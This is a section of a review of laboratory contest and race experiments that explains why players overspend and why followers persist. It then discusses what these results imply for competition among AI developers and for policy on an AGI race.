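Most explanations for overspending come from one-shot contests, where nobody is ahead or behind. Adding them to the plain best-of-three contest for 100 francs can show which ones fit a contest with leaders and followers. In the table, each motive or error is just strong enough to raise the third-battle bid to 33.3 francs, close to what the students bid. The explanations then predict different bids in the second battle.

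| Assumption | First battle | Second battle, leader | Second battle, follower | Third battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players care only about money | 16.4 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 25.0 |
| Winning the contest is worth 33 extra | 21.9 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| Winning each battle is worth 33 extra | 23.0 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 33.3 |
| Each franc the rival earns feels like losing a third of a franc | 18.9 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 33.3 |
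| A third of bids are random, the rest are equilibrium bids | 27.6 | 26.0 | 19.8 | 33.3 |
| Actual average bids | 22.2 | 28.5 | 23.5 | 32.5 |

None of the explanations in the table matches the bids in the second battle, and all of them put the follower's bids too low. A taste for winning the contest fits worst, because it raises every bid by a third and leaves the follower as discouraged as before. A taste for winning each battle fits much better, because it gives the follower something to gain at once. Random bidding comes closest to the follower's bids but makes the first bid too high. The calculation for random bidding is also crude, because it treats mistakes that lose a lot of money as just as likely as mistakes that lose a little.

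### The taste for winning

Sheremeta tested directly for a taste for winning by having participants bid for a prize worth nothing. They had already played 30 rounds of a four-player contest for 120 points, and the instructions made clear that they would have to pay their bids and would receive no money for winning. More than 40% bid something. Those who bid more for the worthless prize had also tended to bid more for the 120 points, although the correlation was modest (0.31).

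Sheremeta acknowledges that these bids may have other explanations. Participants may have felt that the experimenter expected a bid, and those who misunderstood the contest with a prize may also have misunderstood the one without. It is also unclear how to describe the taste mathematically, because it may depend on the size of the prize or the number of rivals.

*Strategic Thinking in Contests* (Bruner, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used written messages to study why people bid as they did. At Appalachian State University, 188 students bid for a prize of 8 tokens, for which the equilibrium bid is 2, first alone and then in teams of two. In the teams, each student suggested a bid and explained it in a message to a partner who had the same financial interest in the result. The students also bid for a prize worth nothing, guessed their opponents' bids and completed tests of impulsiveness and of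 attitudes to risk, losses and other people's earnings.

Students whose messages stressed winning and ignored the cost bid more, both alone and in teams. Such messages were the strongest consistent predictor of bids, even after Bruner and his co-authors controlled for bids for a worthless prize. They suggest that some people enjoy winning only when there is something to win, in which case the zero-prize test would not fully measure this motive.

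Students' beliefs about their opponents also predicted their bids, presumably because those who expected high bids bid high themselves. That is the wrong reaction for someone who cares only about money, because the most profitable reply to a bid of 4 tokens is about 1.7 tokens, less than the most profitable reply to a bid of 2. Students may have wanted to match their opponents or assumed that others thought as they did.

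Followers may persist in all-pay contests because they want to win the next battle for its own sake, like the participants in the tournament of Lauber and his co-authors who paid to win a match that could no longer affect the result. A taste for the final prize can't explain why followers persist, because the equilibrium bid after a first defeat is zero however large the prize. A taste for winning battles could explain much of the bidding in the later battles of a tug-of-war, though not the low first bids. It doesn't apply as easily to Kassab and Xie's race, which has no battles along the way.

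A taste for winning explains only part of how people invested in Nelson and Ryvkin's experiment. From the bids of students who all moved at once, Nelson and Ryvkin estimate that winning was worth 120 points beyond the 240-point prize. If so, people who move in turn should also invest 50% more than predicted. Experienced later movers did, but first movers invested far less than this. In contests with one first mover and two later ones, the adjusted prediction for the first mover is 135 points. Nelson and Ryvkin calculate that the first mover's best investment, given how later movers actually responded, was about 72 points.

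### Mistakes and impulsiveness

Mistakes explain the effect of bid ceilings well. In Sheremeta's four-player contest, random bids would average 30 under the higher ceiling and 20 under the lower one, and actual bids averaged 29.3 and 21.0. This doesn't mean that everyone bid at random, and participants with the higher ceiling may have bid more freely because they had also received more money. But a taste for winning doesn't obviously explain why people bid less than the equilibrium amount of 22.5 when the ceiling was low.

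Small mistakes also reduce expected earnings only slightly. In a two-player lottery contest for 100, bidding 50 instead of 25 against an equilibrium opponent lowers a player's expected earnings from 25 to 16.7. Because one player wins everything and the other nothing, people also learn slowly which bids earn the most. Sheremeta cites experiments in which players instead shared the prize in proportion to their bids, and they bid closer to equilibrium. That result is also consistent with a taste for winning, since nobody wins outright when players share the prize.

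In a race, mistakes should raise spending most when the predicted amount is close to zero, as it usually is for the follower and sometimes for the leader. In quantal response equilibrium, though, costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. In the second battle of the best-of-three, the leaders' overspending cost them little enough to be a mistake, but the followers would have saved about 17 francs by bidding nothing. The followers' bids are therefore harder to attribute to small errors, although 17 francs were worth only 68 cents and the experimenters paid for just two of the 20 contests.

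Some of these people may have bid on impulse. Psychologists measure impulsiveness with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In another review, *Experimental Research on Contests*, Sheremeta (2018) writes that impulsiveness, measured this way, may be one of the most important causes of overbidding. Bruner and his co-authors likewise found that, before they took the messages into account, only this score and beliefs about the opponent significantly predicted bids in the individual contest. An impulsive follower would presumably bid for the next battle without considering that winning it would lead to an expensive deciding battle. No one appears to have tested whether participants who score badly on the quiz are also the ones who persist when they are behind.

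### Misjudged odds

People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for this replaces a probability p with

p^γ/(p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ = 0.61 is the value that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated. A 5% chance then counts as 13%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 95% chance as 79%.

These distortions would make a follower with little chance keep hoping, make a leader who was nearly safe still feel threatened, and make level players invest too little. All three happened in Kassab and Xie's race, at least while the gap was small. The low first bids in the tug-of-war also fit this explanation.

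However, the same formula fails to explain bids in the simplest contest. Sheremeta calculates that it lowers the equilibrium bid of two equal players from 25% of the prize to 13%, whereas real participants bid more than 25%. Misjudged odds could explain these bids only if some other motive also raised every bid. With 15 players, the distortion slightly increases the equilibrium bid, because each player then has only a small chance of winning.

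Players may also misjudge their own ability. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows mathematically that overconfidence can raise or lower effort, depending on how strong it is relative to the number of players. It can lead players to spend more than the prize is worth, and it can keep realistic rivals from entering. This explains little about contests in which players enter bids, since a franc buys everyone the same chance. Overconfidence could matter more in a typing contest like that of Descamps and his co-authors, where a first win made people more confident.

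### Spite and status

Some people want to earn more than their rival and are willing to give up money for it. If two players cared only about the difference between their earnings, each would bid 50 instead of 25 in a lottery contest for 100, because winning would both gain the prize and deny it to the rival. In the best-of-three, such players would have equal stakes in the second battle, so the follower would bid as much as the leader. A weaker form of the motive reduces the follower's discouragement without removing it.

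The evidence for this motive is mixed. Sheremeta cites studies in which spiteful people and people who dislike earning less than others put more effort into contests. Bruner and colleagues cite an experiment by Caleb Cox, one of the co-authors, in which people bid about as much on average against a robot as against a person, though they had no reason to envy the robot. In another experiment in Sheremeta's review, participants overbid less against computers, but they knew in advance what the computer would do, so the game was also easier to understand.

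Spite is an especially poor explanation for why followers invested in Kassab and Xie's experiment. If the leader also invested, the follower's investment gave the leader a bonus point. By spending 0.8 units, a follower could usually raise the leader's costs by no more than 0.6. A spiteful player with no real hope of winning would have done better to quit and deny the leader the bonus.

People who move second may have a different social motive. According to Sheremeta's 2018 review, they often try to equalize the chances of winning instead of maximizing their own earnings. This would lead them to match a rival's bid even when they would earn more by backing down, which is close to what Nelson and Ryvkin observed.

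### Attitudes to risk and loss

People who dislike risk bid less in most lottery-contest experiments, and so do people who dislike losing money. If losses count twice as much as gains, the equilibrium bid in a two-player contest for a prize of 100 falls from 25 to 20. Most participants dislike both risk and losses, which makes overbidding harder to explain.

Risk aversion may still help explain what leaders do. In Kassab and Xie's race, a leader two points ahead could make sure of the prize by paying a little more for high effort, and a cautious person might well do so. But the same caution should have led followers to save their money, so risk aversion does not fit the followers who chased the leader.

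It seems to take at least two causes to explain why followers persist. A wish to win the next battle, or a failure to think past it, explains why a defeat discourages people less than it should. Errors and the hope of winning against long odds can add to their spending. Given that followers persist, leaders' behavior can be nearly explained by mistakes that cost them little and a preference for certainty.

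### Differences between people

Overspending is widespread among participants. In one data set in Sheremeta's 2018 review, almost 80% of people spent more than predicted. The amount they overspent varied greatly, and the same person often bid very differently from one round to the next. In theory, identical players in a lottery contest should all make the same bid every time.

Attitudes to winning, risk and other people's earnings each explain some of the variation between participants. Women bid 25% more than men in one four-player lottery contest, and Sheremeta reports similar results for a best-of-three contest, but the causes are unclear. Gelder and Kovenock sorted participants into types and found that followers can differ just as widely.

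In races, these differences make it harder to compare leaders with followers, since people who spend freely are more likely to get ahead. They also leave a follower unsure what sort of person the leader is. Deng and colleagues note that uncertainty about the cost of effort can weaken discouragement in theory, and uncertainty about a rival's determination may have the same effect. If some leaders relax and others don't, a follower may reasonably bid once more to find out which kind they face. This would fit the behavior of the many followers who try to close a small gap and quit when it grows.

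### Practice helps less when the contest has stages

In one-shot contests, people learn to bid less. After controlling for country differences, Chowdhury and Marini estimate that the overbidding rate is about 45 percentage points higher in single-round experiments than in experiments with repeated play against changing opponents. Sheremeta had found no significant difference in the same data. The students in Nelson and Ryvkin's experiment also reduced their bids over 25 rounds, and by the last five, only those in contests where everyone moved at once still overspent significantly as a group.

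Experience helped less in multi-stage contests. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the gap between actual and predicted spending did not shrink over time in Deck and Sheremeta's tug-of-war or in an earlier game of attack and defense. Kassab and Xie's participants improved, and Mago's students lowered their bids, but both groups remained above the prediction in important positions.

One reason may be that players get less practice in each position. A student who plays 20 best-of-three contests loses the first battle in about ten of them, and wins the second in about four of those ten. It is hard to learn from only four expensive deciding battles that a comeback is worth so little. Leaders have even less chance to learn, since those who overspend usually win.

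### How much of the disagreement comes from design

The experiments differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of any one rule. Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable, but few experimenters have varied the rules that matter most.

**Luck** can't fully explain why followers persisted, because they also did so when progress was certain. It may have mattered in Zizzo's experiment, where followers could hope that the leader would spend and make no progress. When Mago and her co-authors made luck more important, both leaders and followers bid less in the second battle, as predicted.

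Battle rules affect the predictions more than they seem to affect participants' behavior. In several all-pay contests, participants spread their spending as if the battles were partly lotteries. Some of the apparent disagreement about overinvestment therefore comes from comparing similar behavior with different predictions.

Rewards short of outright victory have clearer effects. In the Zurich experiment, followers invested more when a tie paid well. In one version of Mago's contest, students received 25 francs for every battle won, which raised leaders' bids by 8.5 francs and followers' by 4.6. Theory predicted increases of 7.9 and 8.5, so followers' bids rose only about half as much as predicted. Kassab and Xie's knowledge bonus is a different kind of shared gain, but they never removed it, so its effect on followers is unknown.

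A longer contest can raise or lower effort. In Zurich, followers invested more when the game was likely to continue, because they had time to benefit from catching up. In the tug-of-war, where extra rounds mostly added expense, a longer winning margin reduced bids by more than predicted. Kassab and Xie's followers tried slightly harder on the short course than on the long one, although the gaps were the same.

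It is too early to say how much players' effort depends on seeing the gap. Hudja and his co-authors found that a leaderboard lowered investment, while Lemus and Marshall found that it drew many more submissions on Kaggle. Goel and his co-authors varied what students were told, from the rival's exact bid to only who was ahead, and total spending barely changed. But the students always knew something about their position, as did the players in most of the other races. None of the race or tug-of-war experiments in the table compared players who could see the score with players who had no idea whether they were winning.

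## How far the results carry over to AI developers

Anyone who applies these results to AI companies assumes that an organization with a board and a budget process decides roughly as a student in a lab experiment does. They also assume that people would behave similarly with billions of dollars at stake and only one chance to play, and that the rules of the real race are similar enough to those in the experiments. Experimenters have tested the first assumption more than the other two.

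### Deciding together and contributing separately

Sheremeta and Zhang (2009), in *Can Groups Solve the Problem of Over-Bidding in Contests?*, compared individuals with teams of two who discussed their bid before competing. The teams' bids were 25% lower and varied less. Teams also took fewer risks in simple lotteries, which may explain part of the difference. But Sheremeta and Zhang give most weight to what the members learned from talking to each other.

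A 25% cut in spending would remove only part of the usual excess. In one-shot lottery contests, individuals spend a median of 72% more than predicted, so after the cut they would still spend 29% more than predicted.

Discussion between teammates probably matters more than the responsibility of bidding for a partner. In the experiment by Bruner and colleagues, students suggested a team bid before hearing from their teammate, and the average suggestion did not differ significantly from the average bid they had made alone.

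*Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) found that groups whose members each decided separately how much to contribute spent substantially more than individuals, who themselves spent more than predicted. The groups spent even more when members could punish each other. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015), a review of this literature, reports spending of up to five times the equilibrium amount in lottery contests between groups of four.

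Much of that excess need not be a mistake, because loyalty to the group can by itself raise spending to four times the equilibrium amount for selfish players. Suppose winning is worth 100 francs to each of a group's four members. A selfish member who contributes one more franc bears the whole cost but counts only their own 100, so the group's predicted total is 25, the same as for a single player. Members who cared about one another as much as themselves would value the prize at 400, and two such groups would spend 100 each. Sheremeta also considers hostility towards outsiders as an explanation, but finds the evidence for it mixed.

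A company combines both kinds of group, since executives agree on a budget and employees decide how hard to work. In a 1993 field experiment that Sheremeta describes, orange pickers produced 35% more when the more productive team got a bonus. Companies may therefore overspend less on computing power than the laboratory results suggest, and their staff may work harder. A founder who controls a company alone probably behaves more like an individual bidder.

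### When someone else fights the next battle

The little evidence from professionals comes from sport. Huang (2016), in *An Empirical Investigation of individual and Team Contests*, studied professional squash tournaments in which two teams play a best-of-three series, with a different pair of players in each match. The result of the first match did not affect the second. Huang found the same in a laboratory version, although individual effort there did not fit the prediction perfectly.

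In theory, followers have no reason to be discouraged in such a team contest. Suppose each player gets V if their team wins and the players in the last match are equally good. Winning the match before it raises the team's chance of victory from zero to one half if the team is behind, and from one half to one if it is ahead, so the win is worth V/2 to the player either way. In an individual lottery contest, the follower has only V/4 at stake, because the follower must also spend resources on the deciding battle.

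The same could happen in a company whose managers expect their successors, or new investors, to pay for the next generation of models. Those managers would have less reason to give up after a setback than a participant who falls behind in an experiment. But the evidence comes from squash players and from race experiments whose participants were mostly students or paid online volunteers, rather than from people who allocate research budgets. No one has tested whether experienced executives would overinvest in the same games.

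### Higher stakes, less practice

In Kassab and Xie's experiment, leaders wasted 15 cents when they defended a lead a round too early. A company that makes the same mistake could lose billions, so it has good reason to pay people to do the calculation. Quantal response equilibrium predicts that higher stakes reduce errors. Higher stakes may not weaken a taste for winning, however, and if that taste grows with the value of the prize, it could be stronger in a race for a very valuable technology.

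Lack of practice works in the opposite direction. Participants in many contests moved towards equilibrium as they gained experience, but a race to a decisive technology may happen only once. If it does, participants' first decisions are a better guide than their last. Chowdhury and Marini found considerably more overbidding in single-round experiments.

AI companies get practice from competing over successive models. They may learn from this how to win customers, but not whether the final prize is worth what they spend on it. Nobody has measured whether high stakes or inexperience would matter more.

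### Rules that differ from the laboratory's

**More than two rivals** should increase total spending. In equilibrium, four players in a one-shot lottery contest together spend three quarters of the prize's value, compared with half for two players. Chowdhury and Marini's estimates imply that four players would spend roughly 83% more than the equilibrium amount, or about 1.4 times the prize's value. It is much less clear how additional rivals affect a follower's willingness to continue in a long race, since nearly all the race experiments had two players.

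**An unknown finishing line** probably makes followers persist longer. Kassab and Xie's participants could count the remaining steps and see when catching up had become hopeless. An AI company that is behind can't, and may reasonably hope that the race is longer than the leader thinks. If companies doubt that the goal can be reached at all, however, a rival's public failures should discourage them all. Level players also wouldn't know when to make a final burst of spending.

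Revenue that AI developers earn before anyone wins should also keep trailing developers in the race, as rewards short of outright victory did in the laboratory. It makes overinvestment harder to identify, because some spending pays for itself during the race.

**Hidden progress** could raise or lower spending. Developers can test their rivals' released models but not the ones still in development. The leaderboard experiments had conflicting results, so they don't support a general prediction.

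**Outside investors** may lead a company to spend more if its managers don't bear the full cost. In a lottery contest, managers who enjoy the whole prize but bear only half of each dollar spent would bid V/2 instead of V/4. Every bid in the best-of-three would also double, so a follower would still cut back by the same proportion. But investors can withdraw from a company that has fallen behind, even if its managers want to continue. None of the race experiments let participants spend an investor's money, so the net effect is unknown.

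None of these games included **harm to third parties**. Even in the game framed as an AI race, a setback hurt only the winner. Some people might hold back to protect strangers, but others might reason that a rival would cause the harm anyway. No laboratory result shows which response would be more common.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

Rivals may race even when racing is likely to ruin them too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

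Each company in the model divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win.

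An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI earns the winner 100 if all goes well, while a catastrophe costs every company 400 and leaves no prize. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the winner can expect 90 − 40 = 50. At a 30% risk, the winner can expect 70 − 120 = −50 and each loser −120. Every company would then prefer that nobody built AGI, but would still rather win than see a rival win.

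Going faster then has two effects. It brings an expected loss closer, which is bad for a company that discounts the future, but it also makes the company more likely to be the winner. If the discount rate is 10% a year and the rivals together have a chance Y of succeeding in any year, a slight increase in speed pays when

70 · Y > 50 · 0.10, or Y > 7.1%.

The 70 is the difference between winning and losing, and the right-hand side is the benefit of delaying a loss of 50 for a year. If each rival has a 3% chance of winning per year, a company with two rivals should slow down and a company with three should speed up. The example assumes that speed takes no resources and that the risk is fixed, whereas in the model more speed leaves fewer resources for safety.

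The loss from the catastrophe does not affect the difference of 70, because winners and losers suffer it equally. But in the example, a larger expected loss still makes delay more valuable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the shared loss cancels out of the equilibrium conditions, so even an enormous potential disaster does not deter rivals who fear coming second.

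### Why one remedy may not be enough

Companies in these models race because of their incentives, not because they miscalculate or enjoy winning for its own sake. Any overspending like that seen in the laboratory would add to the equilibrium level of spending, unless the equilibrium already requires maximum effort. In that case, mistakes can only reduce spending, as they did when Kassab and Xie's players started level.

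Discussion and better analysis might reduce overspending, as they seem to have done for the teams in Sheremeta and Zhang's experiment. They would not stop a race that is itself the equilibrium, because a company that calculated perfectly would still take part.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some circumstances, including a credible commitment by a company to go more slowly. In their model, rivals respond by slowing down too, and all the companies can end up better off. The laboratory evidence on whether people would respond this way is mixed. Participants in the framed AI race tended to answer Unsafe choices with Unsafe choices, so they might also answer restraint with restraint. But some of Kassab and Xie's leaders kept up high effort against followers who had given up, and a company that wants to win above all else might see a rival's restraint as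 an opportunity.

Having fewer companies could reduce both problems. It lowers the risk in the model, and people overbid less in one-shot contests with fewer players.

Limits on resources are harder to judge. In the model, more resources per company always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because companies can then do more safety work as well as develop faster. A government that restricted computing power in such a market could therefore increase the risk. However, if executives also had a strong taste for winning, they might spend the extra resources on speed, which would weaken the case for allowing companies more resources.

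The fourth option is a public project that puts safety first. It could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful. Whether it works depends on how the companies react, as it does with a private commitment. None of the race experiments included a public competitor with different goals.

In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to support regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that common rules can relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A company can therefore call for regulation while racing without being inconsistent.

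### Language models as contestants

Researchers have begun to use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants, and companies may delegate some competitive decisions to them. There is little direct evidence on how the models would behave in a spending race. For *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) looked for published comparisons of language models and people in lottery contests or all-pay auctions and found none. In the other strategic games that Teo reviews, models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people.

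Results from ordinary auctions suggest that language models might not overspend as people do. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that people bid too much in these auctions, while most of the models that deviated from theory bid too little. A model that reasoned at length before answering bid almost exactly as theory predicts when bidders had private values.

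In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including an all-pay auction. Their competitiveness scores were similar, from 0.28 to 0.38, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. If the same holds in AI races, the choice of model could matter more for whether rivals reach a truce than for how they compete without one.

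Playing close to theory doesn't guarantee success against people. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. More than 200 people took part in the first tournament, and language models joined later ones. The people outperformed the models and seemed to treat them much like human opponents.

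The framed AI race is the closest existing test. Pham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the cap on the risk of a setback was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, a much sharper response than people showed. Instructions had a more general effect. All seven models tested with different descriptions of the company's executive chose Unsafe more often, by 50 to 98 percentage points, when the prompt called the executive highly risk-seeking rather than highly cautious.

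In races with three to five players and no description of its attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With risk-seeking descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last. Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, hardly responded to its position. Adding competitors did not steadily increase Unsafe play in either model, though each extra player also changed the payoffs. These models are therefore poor substitutes for executives, and a company that delegated such choices to one might get whatever attitude to risk the prompt implied.

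### A tie or a small gap

The leading AI developers were close together in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reported in November that Google's newest model ranked third, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Three weeks earlier, another Google model, available only to selected users, had ranked first. The experimental conditions closest to this situation are those in which competitors are tied or separated by a small gap.

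In some models, rational players who are level go as fast as possible, so heavy spending by closely matched AI companies is not evidence of irrationality. If one company pulled ahead, the more relevant finding would be that followers in the experiments chase for longer than is profitable.

No one can say how many months of lead in AI correspond to two points in that race. How large a gap should end a race depends on how quickly the leader notices that a follower is trying to catch up, and on whether leads last. If new methods regularly erase the leader's advantage, as in the volatile contests of Deng and colleagues, followers have good reason to continue even when far behind.

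### Using the evidence for policy

The experiments are more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size. Sheremeta finds that groups spend far more than predicted but mostly respond to rule changes as theory predicts. The main exception is group size, since larger groups win more often even where theory predicts otherwise. A government that wanted to keep lagging research teams active could therefore reasonably expect payments for intermediate results to help, although the experiments don't show how large those payments should be.

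The results also count against policies that depend on people backing down as soon as theory predicts. For example, a subsidy meant to give one developer a decisive lead might lead rivals to spend heavily trying to catch up. Raising a company's own risk of a setback might improve safety less than expected, since participants in the framed AI race chose Unsafe about equally often with caps of 60% and 90%.

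The experiments are a weaker guide to how much AI companies should spend. An experimenter knows the prize and can calculate equilibrium spending. Nobody knows what winning the AI race is worth, or whether it will have a single winner, so nobody can say how far current budgets are above or below equilibrium. Even if budgets matched the equilibrium, the public might want less spending because of the danger, or more because outsiders benefit from the research. A regulator would need separate evidence on those harms and benefits before setting a limit.
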